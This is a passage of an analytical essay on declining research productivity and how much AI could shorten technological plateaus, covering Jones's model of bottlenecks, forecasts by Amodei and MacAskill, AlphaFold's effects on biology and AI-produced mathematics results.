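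Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth per researcher should be the benchmark. Total factor productivity was about 2.5 times as high in the 2000s as in the 1930s, so 1% growth was an absolute gain about 2.5 times as large. A rough correction for this reduces the fall in research productivity across the whole economy from 41-fold to about 16-fold, which is still a large decline.

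#### The ability of researchers

Perhaps the average researcher has become worse at finding ideas, rather than ideas becoming harder to find. If the most able people go into research first, tripling the research share of the labour force will lower the average ability of researchers. Ekerdt and Wu tried to estimate by how much.

They couldn't observe ability directly, so they inferred it from pay. Researchers who left for other work had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the edge of the profession are less able than its average member. Earnings among researchers have also become more unequal since 1960, as one would expect if the profession had taken in a wider range of people. A model fitted to these patterns implies that average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The published version, quoted in Smith's *A golden age of science is coming* (2026), gives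 a range of 37% to 53%.

Nearly all of the fall comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who become researchers has actually declined.

Other evidence supports this. Scientists and engineers in a survey of Americans who were young in the late 1990s scored lower on tests than those in a similar survey begun in 1979, and workers in other occupations showed no such drop. American inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations per year of patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year. Ekerdt and Wu warn that the patent result could also be explained by the burden of knowledge, under which newcomers take longer to become productive.

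A fall in average ability of 37% to 53% over about 60 years is roughly 0.8% to 1.2% a year. Research productivity for the whole economy fell by about 5% a year, although over a longer period. Lower average ability could therefore explain roughly a sixth to a quarter of the decline, and other causes would have to explain the rest.

It matters more for the future than for the past, because this part of the decline should stop once the research share of the labour force stops rising. In the growth models that Ekerdt and Wu use, long-run growth is:

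g = n / (1 − φ)

Here n is the growth rate of the labour force, and φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for new knowledge. The lower φ is, the faster ideas get harder to find. Suppose productivity has grown by 1% a year while the number of researchers grew by 2.5%. If the researchers' ability stayed constant, 1 − φ must be 2.5. If their ability fell by 1.2% a year, effective research grew by only 1.3%, and 1 − φ is 1.3. With a labour force growing at 0.5% a year, long-run growth is 0.2% a year in the first case and almost 0.4% in the second. Using real data, Ekerdt and Wu find that correcting for the fall in ability makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high.

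All of this depends on pay being a fair measure of research ability. But scientists' pay also reflects bargaining, industry and luck, and the most valuable discoveries often earn their discoverers very little.

#### Harder ideas or worse institutions

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* establishes that each unit of research yields less growth than it used to. Ritter points out that this mostly doesn't answer the question in the title, because ideas becoming harder to find is only one of many possible causes.

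Many economists favour that cause. They think either that earlier researchers took the easy discoveries or that the burden of knowledge has grown. The burden of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because, as Ritter notes, the number of active researchers has grown a great deal even after adjusting for longer training. The White House's science office appears instead to blame institutional problems at universities and the federal agencies that fund them. Others think the problem is in the markets that turn discoveries into products.

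American institutions are unlikely to be the main cause of the slowdown, though they may well have become worse at funding science. Private companies pay for most chip research, and research productivity fell faster there than in the economy as a whole. Ekerdt and Wu found that across 18 developed countries, the number of researchers doubled between 1980 and 2010, while productivity growth stayed at around 1% a year until 2000 and then dropped. A cause specific to the American government would probably not explain a pattern shared by so many countries, but bureaucracy may have grown in many of them at once.

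Research can still be a good investment when its productivity is low. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, estimates that a dollar of federal research outside defence adds $2 to $5 to national output over three decades, according to Ritter. Each researcher can raise output by a much smaller percentage than before, but that percentage applies to an economy that has become many times larger.

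### Papers and patents as evidence

Productivity figures reflect much besides discovery, so some researchers have looked for a slowdown in the scientific record itself. The best-known result is by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, who reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents had become far less "disruptive" since 1945. They used the CD index, which treats a paper as disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it was built on:

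CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 10 and B and R are both 5, the index is (10 − 5) / 20, or 0.25. The index lies between −1 and +1. The average index fell by around 90%, to near zero, in a range of disciplines.

*Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. In August 2026, *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues, who argue that most of the decline comes from faulty records, in which the database lists a paper with no references. Such a paper has no listed references for later papers to cite, so B and R are zero and the index is automatically 1. In the example above, losing the reference list would raise the score from 0.25 to 1.

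Missing references could produce a large decline on their own. Suppose papers without references score 1 and all others score 0. If 20% of old papers and 5% of recent ones lack references, the average falls from 0.20 to 0.05, or by 75%, even if science has not changed. Park and colleagues have replied by criticizing their critics' data and methods. The two groups used different databases, partly because the original one is commercial and its owners did not allow Park and colleagues to share it. Curry and Waltman decline to say who is right.

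The 90% figure is weak evidence until someone settles the matter with open data. Another known problem with the index is that reference lists have become longer. Authors who cite more papers are more likely to cite a paper's references along with it, which lowers the paper's index even if they think just as highly of it.

Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *AI speeds up science, but scientists should guide its direction*, applied a version of the same index to nearly 41 million papers. The share of papers scoring above zero fell from 50% to 20% between 1965 and 2020. A paper with no recorded references always scores above zero, so the same fault could affect this figure unless they removed such papers. Over the same period, the share citing unusual combinations of journals rose from 35% to 55%. Li, Lin and Wu read the decline as a change in the kind of progress, not necessarily in the amount, with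 scientists now more often combining existing ideas and less often replacing them.

Even if the original finding is correct, it fits the second claim better than the first. Park and colleagues also reported that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed roughly constant. Getting the same number from many more researchers means that research productivity has fallen, as it has with chips, but not that breakthroughs have become rarer.

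Johan Chu and James Evans proposed that a field's growth could slow the turnover of its leading ideas. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), they examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. As a field published more papers each year, its most-cited papers took a larger share of all citations and stayed the most cited for longer. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000.

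They suggest that people who can't read everything fall back on well-known papers, so a new idea has trouble gathering attention before more papers arrive. If this is right, adding researchers to a large field could make each of them less effective even when good ideas are plentiful, and limited attention would explain part of the fall in research productivity.

The pattern has other explanations, since fields also get older as they grow and may have settled their basic questions. Citations are also an imprecise measure of which ideas lead a field. Li and colleagues mention that a 1976 paper describing a quick way to measure protein concentration has been among the most-cited in biology every year since 1982. Biologists cite it because they still use the method, and its popularity has not kept them from having new ideas.

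## How AI could shorten a plateau, and by how much

AI can shorten a plateau only by addressing its cause, so its effect depends on whether a field has hit a physical limit, has a tangled design, is short of easy ideas or has lost people's interest. Even where AI helps, the work it can't do limits the gain. Benjamin Jones, the economist who proposed the burden of knowledge, has built a model that quantifies this limit.

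### What AI can do about each cause

AI may shorten a plateau by helping engineers more quickly find a method with a higher limit. It can't raise a limit set by physics, such as the one that stopped silicon clock speeds from rising. If new methods arrive twice as often and each raises the limit by as much as before, the technology improves about twice as fast.

Looking for a new method often means searching through a huge number of combinations, which suits computers. In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors without knowing what is behind them. AI can predict some of what researchers would find. GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind, learned from known stable materials and proposed about ten times as many new ones. Chemists still have to make the promising materials and test whether they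 are useful.

Engineers also have to search for improvements to complex designs. In the model by McNerney and colleagues, suppose they have made 1,000 attempts over 20 years and the total number of attempts must grow eightfold each time cost halves. The next halving needs 7,000 more attempts, which would take 140 years at the old pace. If AI and simulation let engineers make ten times as many attempts a year, it would take 14 years. But the halving after that needs another 56,000 attempts, or 112 years at the faster pace. AI might help more by finding a design whose parts depend less on each other, since that would make every later improvement easier.

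All this assumes that a simulation can replace a prototype. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) reports that using AI together with supercomputers correlates strongly with producing research that is both very novel and highly influential. That is encouraging, but the best-funded groups probably also have the best computers, so funding may explain some of the correlation.

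When ideas get harder to find, a field needs more research effort to keep up its pace, and AI can supply some of it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that adding computers to an area of research is much quicker and cheaper than training more people, which takes years. AI could also ease the burden of knowledge. Jones cites research showing that scientists' work tends to have less impact the further they move from their previous topics, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s. A language model is trained on text about nearly every topic, so it can suggest a technique from a field its user has never studied, although the user is least able to spot its mistakes in such a field.

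AI may mostly find the easy ideas that people overlooked. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can't reach the high branches. In March 2026, agents could improve leading algorithms by about as much as a week of skilled human work, but running an agent twice didn't give two weeks' worth. Better agents can find harder ideas, so this limit should rise as AI improves.

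Scannell and Bosley found that in drug research, better tests can matter far more than extra candidate drugs. AI could therefore help a lot by predicting patients' responses better, but it would do little for a field with poor tests if it only proposed more candidates.

AI can do least about a plateau that comes from lack of demand. Cheaper research may make an abandoned method worth trying again. For example, a project that would cost $100 million and earn $60 million makes sense if AI cuts the cost to $40 million. But supersonic airliners designed by AI would still need passengers willing to pay for the fuel.

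### Jones's model of research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Jones asks how fast a laboratory with a fixed budget can improve some outcome, such as the survival of cancer patients or the productivity of a factory. The laboratory has to carry out many research tasks, and its progress depends on how much of each it gets done. Jones calls this relationship the idea production function:

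Rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Z is the current level of the outcome, r is the amount of a given task that the laboratory gets done, and ζ is a constant that sets the scale. The parameter φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as the outcome improves, and θ sets the strength of bottlenecks by determining what kind of average the formula takes.

Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and one of them improves. The table shows the new average.

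| θ | Kind of average | One task 10 times better | One task infinitely better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 5.5 | No limit |
| 0 | Geometric | 3.2 | No limit |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.8 | 2 |
| −∞ | Lowest value | 1 | 1 |

Jones assumes that θ is below zero and uses −1, the harmonic mean, in most of his examples. The −1 case is like a project with two year-long tasks done one after the other. Doing one of them instantly only makes the project twice as fast.

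In the model, people can do any task, but machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do only some. Their effect depends on the share of tasks they can do and how productive they are at those tasks. The laboratory gives a task to a machine only if that is cheaper. If a person solves a problem for $100 and an AI solves it equally well for $10, the AI has a tenfold cost advantage.

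The laboratory then divides its budget to make progress as fast as possible. When θ is −1, tasks that take up a third of the spending under this division also take up a third of the time.

#### Making existing machines better

Wages make up about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones assigns the remaining third to machines. If those machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, those tasks would take no time, which would make progress 1.5 times as fast. They would also cost nothing, so a laboratory could spend 1.5 times as much on everything else and get it done 1.5 times as fast. Together, these gains would make progress 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, times as fast.

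Large but finite increases in machine productivity give most of the gain that infinite productivity would. Making machines ten times as productive as they are today speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and making them a hundred times as productive speeds it up by a factor of about 2.0.

Even 2.25 is a high estimate, because non-labour spending also includes buildings, materials and equipment such as particle accelerators, which better software doesn't replace. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, five-sixths of the original spending remains, and the limit falls to 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44.

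#### Taking over human tasks

The limit rises quickly once AI takes over work that people do now. With infinitely productive machines, Jones's result can be written as:

Highest speed-up factor = (1 / share of original spending that remains)^(1 − 1/θ)

The speed-up factor is the rate of progress with AI divided by the rate without it, for the same budget. With θ at −1, the exponent is 2. If AI does 25% of the human tasks and all the machine tasks, the remaining tasks account for half of the original spending, and the limit on the speed-up is 2², or 4. If AI does 90% of the human tasks instead, the remaining tasks account for one-fifteenth, and the limit is 15², or 225.

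| Tasks at which AI or other machines are infinitely productive | Share of original spending that remains | Highest speed-up factor | Limit if the money saved can't speed up the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of current machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| All current machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| All of these and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| All of these and 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 | 3 |
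| All of these and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 | 15 |

The last column, which is not in Jones's analysis, drops his assumption that the laboratory can always buy more of the remaining work at the same price. That assumption is reasonable for one laboratory, which can hire people from elsewhere, but less safe if every laboratory in a field saves money at once and tries to hire the same few specialists.

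The figure of 225 also assumes that machines have unlimited productivity. If machines do half of all tasks today and then take over 90% of the rest, the speed-up is about 14-fold if they become ten times as productive and about 59-fold if they become a hundred times as productive.

Jones also calculates what a tenfold speed-up would require, a figure chosen because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. AI would have to take over about half of human research tasks even if it were infinitely good at them. If it took over 60% of tasks, machines would need to become about 100 times as productive as today's, and at 80% only about ten times. AI that is fairly good at most tasks would therefore help more than AI that is extremely good at a few. But there is no speed-up if the machine doing a task costs as much as the person it replaces.

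#### Whether the speed-up lasts

These factors describe what happens at first. Later growth depends on φ. If φ is 1, a constant amount of research produces constant percentage growth. If φ is below 1, as the evidence suggests for computer chips and the whole economy, each further percentage gain takes more research. If φ is below zero, even the absolute gains from a constant amount of research shrink.

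With a constant research effort, this doesn't change how much time AI saves on a given improvement, because research that runs 2.25 times as fast reaches any level of performance in 1/2.25 of the time, whatever the value of φ. But it does mean a single improvement in AI can't keep growth high forever.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse base their figures for the whole economy on the work of Bloom and colleagues. These figures imply a φ of about −1.4 and productivity growth of 1.25% a year when research effort grows by 4%. If AI suddenly made research 2.25 times as productive, growth would jump to 2.8% a year, then fall to 2.1% after ten years and 1.4% after 50. Technology would end up about 40% ahead of where it would otherwise have been, a gain equal to about 27 years of normal progress. Growth would stay at 2.8% only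 if AI kept improving or research effort grew faster.

### From a speed-up to a shorter wait

The figures in this table are a rough calculation from Jones's speed-up factors, which he doesn't convert into plateau lengths. They assume a field that would otherwise have waited 20 years for its next improvement. The last column also assumes that ten of those years go to trials or construction that AI can't speed up.

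| Speed-up factor | Wait if all the work speeds up | Wait if half of it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 13.9 years | 16.9 years |
| 2.25 | 8.9 years | 14.4 years |
| 4 | 5.0 years | 12.5 years |
| 225 | About a month | 10.0 years |

Jones's model leaves out tasks that take a fixed amount of time. In the model, a laboratory can always finish a slow task sooner by spending more on it. In practice, a laboratory can pay for a larger clinical trial, but it can't learn within one year whether patients survive for five. When half of the wait is fixed, speeding up the other half by a factor of 225 instead of 4 saves only another two and a half years.

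AI can shorten a wait without making any single test faster. Suppose a drug company tests one candidate at a time, each test takes five years, and one candidate in four works. The company will need four tests on average, or 20 years. If AI helps it choose better candidates, so that one in two works, the average falls to ten years. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues more generally that even where experiments remain the slowest step, AI can compare past results with competing hypotheses and improve the design of the next experiment.

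The company could also test four candidates at once. With the original odds, each round then has a 68% chance of at least one success, and the average wait is 7.3 years. If the company also chooses better candidates, the average wait is 5.3 years. The wait can't fall below the five years that one test takes, and parallel tests cost more. They also help less if the candidates all rest on the same mistaken idea about the disease, because then they will probably fail together.

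None of this speeds up long-run progress if the improvements shrink as much as the waits between them do, which could happen if AI agents mostly find the easy ones.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The results depend heavily on θ. If AI and other machines leave half of the original spending in place, the highest possible speed-up is 2.8 when θ is −2, 4 when it is −1, 8 when it is −0.5 and 64 when it is −0.2.

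Jones takes the value of −1 mainly from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated how the results of scientific and inventive work depend on the mix of people who do it. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields and found that it was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field.

This is evidence that weak contributions hold a team back, but it comes from differences between people. Nobody on a human team does their part of the work a million times faster than their colleagues. Jones acknowledges that the study didn't vary what machines could do, although he thinks the same principles apply.

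Jones's other evidence does involve machines. A computer takes about a minute to do a large statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet progress in understanding the economy hasn't sped up nearly as much. Economists have had decades to reorganise their work around computers, so slow adjustment doesn't fully explain the difference. But statistical calculation is only one of their tasks, and Jones admits that progress in economics is hard to measure.

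Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons why estimates like these may exaggerate bottlenecks. The note is about AI research and uses estimates of how well workers and equipment can replace each other in ordinary industries, but much of the reasoning applies more widely:

- The estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment varied by about a factor of two. AI could increase the amount of thinking in research by many thousandfold.
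- Bottlenecks look weaker over longer periods, perhaps because firms invent new ways of working that make better use of whatever they have plenty of.
- The data show what happens when a firm adds workers, but not what happens when all its workers become much smarter or think much faster.
- A field may have several routes to the same goal and need only one that isn't blocked.

The objection that research could be reorganised is the strongest of these, because Jones's calculations keep the list of tasks the same while AI improves. Scientists with almost unlimited analysis would probably plan their work differently. They might run thousands of simulations before each experiment or choose problems that need fewer experiments. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that contract laboratories could offer experiments as services that AI systems order through software.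 People would no longer have to pass along every request, but cells would still take days to grow.

How much AI could shorten a plateau depends on the field. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that mathematicians can do the whole process on a computer, including the final check of a proof. It predicts that in most other sciences, physical evidence, validation and the choice of what to work on will become the scarce resources. New tools can also create new work for people. In particle physics, an example Jones credits to the economist Bronwyn Hall, computers transformed important tasks, but people still do a large share of the research.

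A value of −1 therefore seems reasonable for the first years after a new AI tool arrives in a field that depends on experiments. It is probably too pessimistic over several decades, or for work done entirely on computers. Jones proposes that researchers measure θ directly by breaking a project into small tasks, changing how well people or AI perform some of them, and seeing how much the final result improves. The benchmark PaperBench already divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately.

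### Forecasts of a century's progress in a decade

Some people expect speed-ups far larger than 1.44 or 2.25. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

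Amodei's forecast accounts for five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. Over time, AI could work around many of them, for instance by inventing a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals. But Amodei doubts that even powerful AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence.

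Amodei mainly argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that talent limits them more than money or equipment does. The same few people often make several of them. Some could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. The delay suggests that talent was the limit, but such examples are easy to pick out in hindsight, and biologists spent some of those years on experiments to find out what CRISPR did.

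Clinical trials are the obvious obstacle. Amodei argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work, so companies need large studies to detect any benefit. Very effective treatments can win approval faster, as COVID vaccines did in nine months. If AI mostly produces drugs with large effects, trials could become shorter. But a drug that slows ageing or prevents Alzheimer's may take years to show its effect, however good it is, whereas a vaccine against a common infection shows its effect within weeks or months.

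Amodei and Jones disagree less about bottlenecks than the gap between their numbers suggests. The AI Amodei describes does nearly everything a biologist does, including directing laboratory robots and telling people which experiments to run. In Jones's model, a tenfold speed-up is possible once AI takes over a little more than half of human research tasks, if it is good enough at them. The speed-up then depends on how many of those tasks AI can take over and how much of the remaining work takes a fixed amount of time.

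*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) supports Amodei's range with a simpler calculation. If 90% of scientific work is routine and the other 10% consists of insights that have to come one after another, progress can become at most ten times as fast, and only if the routine work takes no time at all. If AI makes the routine work ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is only about 5.3, close to the bottom of Amodei's range.

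MacAskill and Moorhouse make a broader forecast: a century of technological progress, at the average pace of the last hundred years, in a single decade. They think this is more likely than not in the ten years after AI systems together do as much research thinking as all human researchers. They estimate how much research effort this would take in two steps:

1. Making technology improve ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times as much research effort, not ten times, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.
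2. Ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast. Effort therefore has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, or about 29-fold over the decade.

Together, these steps require about 620 times as much effort. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year, which makes it about ten million times as large after a decade. In their model, that would be enough for more than 300 years of progress. They then raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, but this is still only about a thousandth of the growth in that scenario.

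That margin depends on how they combine thinking with physical work. They use a geometric mean that gives thinking a weight of 70% and physical work 30%. With ten million times as much thinking and no more laboratories, research becomes about 79,000 times as productive, before allowing for duplication or a shortage of ideas. With a harmonic mean and the same weights, research could become at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as productive, however much thinking was added. The forecast of a century's progress in a decade therefore rests largely on the assumption that enough thinking can make up for almost any shortage of experiments.

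In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse test a less favourable assumption, that each added researcher finds less useful work to do in parallel with the others. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort then raises productivity growth to about 20% a year, not far above the 15% they need. They concede that this makes their case no longer clear, especially since the calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

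They have several replies to the worry about experiments. AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and automate them. In fields such as materials science and robotics, good simulations could often replace physical tests. These replies are plausible, but they mostly describe ways to ease the bottleneck gradually. Building and automating laboratories takes years, and a simulation of something new needs checking against real experiments before anyone can rely on it.

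They also argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, software and computational biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. Jones disagrees, because the economy has bottlenecks too. If research stalls in many fields, Baumol's cost disease would hold growth down a second time. A century of progress in mathematics also wouldn't do much for patients waiting for an Alzheimer's treatment.

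A much smaller speed-up could still matter a lot. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, roughly his factor of 1.44, productivity would rise about 47-fold over 150 years instead of 15-fold. But with φ below 1, growth would stay that high only if AI kept improving or research effort grew faster.

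## What AI has done in fields where progress had stalled

AI ended a standstill of more than 20 years in protein structure prediction, and it has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Its record in materials and medicine is weaker, mainly because researchers have to make and test a substance before they know whether the AI's prediction was right.

### Protein structure prediction

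A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a particular shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). Since the 1970s, researchers have found the shapes of about 130,000 distinct proteins, less than 0.1% of those whose amino acid order they know.

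For half a century, biologists have tried to calculate a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. They can't test every possible shape, because a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 of them, and checking 10^13 a second would take more than 10^16 times the age of the universe.

In 1994, researchers set up a contest called CASP to measure progress in predicting the shapes of proteins. Every two years, teams predict shapes that other scientists have solved but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures the share of amino acids that a team places close enough to their true positions. The judges treat a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result.

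| Contest | Average score of the best team |
|---|---|
| Up to 2016 | Rarely above 40 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | Nearly 60 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | Nearly 90 |

Google DeepMind built both versions of AlphaFold. On this measure, a plateau of about 22 years ended in two steps.

The scores didn't reflect some earlier progress, though. Couteiral writes in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that the breakthrough owed much to a decade of slow work on one idea. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching change in the other. Comparing the same protein across many species can therefore show which parts lie close together. AlphaFold 2 made much better use of these patterns than earlier programs, and it works nearly as well without the known structure of a similar protein to copy from.

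DeepMind also had unusually good data. Structural biologists have shared their results in the public Protein Data Bank since the 1970s, and since the 1990s they have had to do so to publish a paper. Producing 130,000 structures again at $100,000 each would cost about $13 billion. Few stalled fields have both data like this and a test like CASP, which set a clear target and which nobody could pass by memorising published answers.

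#### What biologists did with the predictions

DeepMind released its first 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021, including those of almost all human proteins, and had published more than 200 million a year later. Hill and Stein found that biologists kept solving structures through expensive experiments at almost the same rate. The biologists often used AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point for interpreting their experimental data.

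One reason is that AlphaFold 2 predicts only a protein's static shape, while structural biologists also study how proteins move and how they bind to drugs and other molecules. Hill and Stein add that specialists may prefer to keep doing the experiments they trained for.

Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's effect on other research by comparing proteins that already had an experimental structure with those that didn't. AlphaFold gave biologists much more new information about the proteins without one, which made up 92% of the roughly 570,000 in the sample. Basic research on these proteins grew by 15% to 40% relative to the others. Some of this increase may be work that would otherwise have gone to better-known proteins, so biology as a whole may have sped up by less.

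The biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation, but not how Bouncer recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure for a little-studied protein, Tmem81, helped the researchers guess that three sperm proteins form a complex that binds to Bouncer. They then had to confirm this with experiments.

Other studies disagree about whether AlphaFold has led biologists towards unfamiliar proteins:

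- Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found that new experimental structures rose by 41% for proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently throughout. Structures of proteins that biologists had already studied rose by 64%, while first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise.
- Qian (2026), whose work Hill and Stein summarise, found that structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, especially if few other researchers needed their structures.
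- Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out.

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Hill and Stein counted all new structures over time. Mohnen and Gans compared well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones, so they would find an increase even if laboratories had only moved effort from one group to the other. This difference can't explain why Qian saw a move in the opposite direction. The studies provide stronger evidence that AlphaFold hasn't made experiments redundant than that it has broadened or narrowed biology.

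Researchers' choice of which protein structures to determine also matters for later AI systems, which learn from those structures. Mohnen and Gans found that researchers were determining more structures of proteins in new positions or bound to other molecules, but fewer with entirely new folds. Future systems may therefore get better at familiar proteins but still have little data on unusual ones.

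AlphaFold also changed who works in the field. Cavalli (2024), which Hill and Stein also summarise, found that rival prediction laboratories run by life scientists hired more computer scientists after AlphaFold's first version appeared in 2018.

AlphaFold has clearly helped basic research, but there is no clear evidence yet that it has helped medicine. In the three years after the release, Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug tests on proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly revealed. They could have missed an increase, because their estimates are noisy and drug companies don't publish much of this work.

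### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased AI model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that the 372 results each solve an open problem or make substantial progress on one. The success rate was therefore about 9%.

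*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If the failed attempts used as much computing, each success took the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, which is still very little.

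OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports an earlier set of ten results. Finding all ten solutions also cost little, roughly $2,000 in computing, although people helped the model write them up.

Such low costs suggest that some problems had stayed open because few people had spent much time on them. Mathematicians have far more open questions than they can work on, so a problem can stay open for 30 years while getting little attention. But this explanation doesn't fit the results that OpenAI released in November, some of which are on problems that many experts had tried to solve.

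#### Two old problems in optimisation

Linear programming means finding the best option under a set of simple limits, such as the cheapest mix of foods that supplies enough of every nutrient. The limits form a flat-sided shape, usually in many dimensions, and the best option lies at one of its corners. The widely used simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner until no neighboring corner is better.

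The length of this walk depends partly on how far apart the corners can be. In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that corners are never more than n − d steps apart, where n is the number of flat sides and d is the number of dimensions (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so the limit is three steps, which is the distance between its opposite corners.

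Francisco Santos disproved the Hirsch conjecture in 2010 with a shape whose corners were up to 5% further apart. Mathematicians then turned to a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allowed more steps as long as their number grew no faster than some fixed power of n and d. Gil Kalai organised a public online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle it but failed. OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial version in November 2026, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The same release settled the sunflower conjecture, a question from 1960 about overlapping sets that another of Kalai's collaborations had failed to settle.

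OpenAI's model also solved a problem in linear programming that dated from 1979. That year, Leonid Khachiyan showed that an existing technique, the ellipsoid method, could solve any linear program efficiently, but the number of arithmetic steps grew with the number of digits in the data. Nobody knew whether an efficient method could avoid this growth until the model found one 47 years later.

Neither result has an obvious practical use yet. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the smallest shape in OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Real software also doesn't follow the edges exactly, because it changes the limits slightly to avoid getting stuck. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a version of the simplex method with such changes is efficient. The new result shows that the changes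 help, but programmers were already using them.

The linear programming method could matter more, but "efficient" here means only that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If that power were 10, a problem of size 1,000 would take 10^30 steps, and a computer doing 10^18 steps a second would need over 30,000 years. Engineers will have to test whether the new method beats existing software.

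#### How a solved problem differs from a rising measure

An open problem counts as unsolved until someone solves it, so it has no measure of performance that could level off. A problem's age is therefore weak evidence of how fast its field was moving. Mathematics as a whole was advancing while these problems stayed open.

Matrix multiplication is closer to a true plateau because a number measures its progress. A matrix is a square table of numbers, and with the school method, multiplying two of them takes eight times (2^3) as much work when their width doubles. Mathematicians have tried to lower that exponent from 3. Volker Strassen reached 2.81 in 1969, and others had reached 2.376 by 1990. Over the next 34 years, the exponent fell only to 2.371. In November 2026, OpenAI's model put it at 9/4, or 2.25, according to the Chinese news portal 网易's *震撼：OpenAI破解矩阵乘法指数，答案是9/4！连破8大世纪数学悬案* (2026).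 That drop is almost 30 times as large as the one over the previous 34 years.

Even here, a record exponent doesn't by itself make any computer faster. The exponent describes how the work grows for extremely large matrices, and the methods behind the lowest exponents have so much overhead that programmers don't use them.

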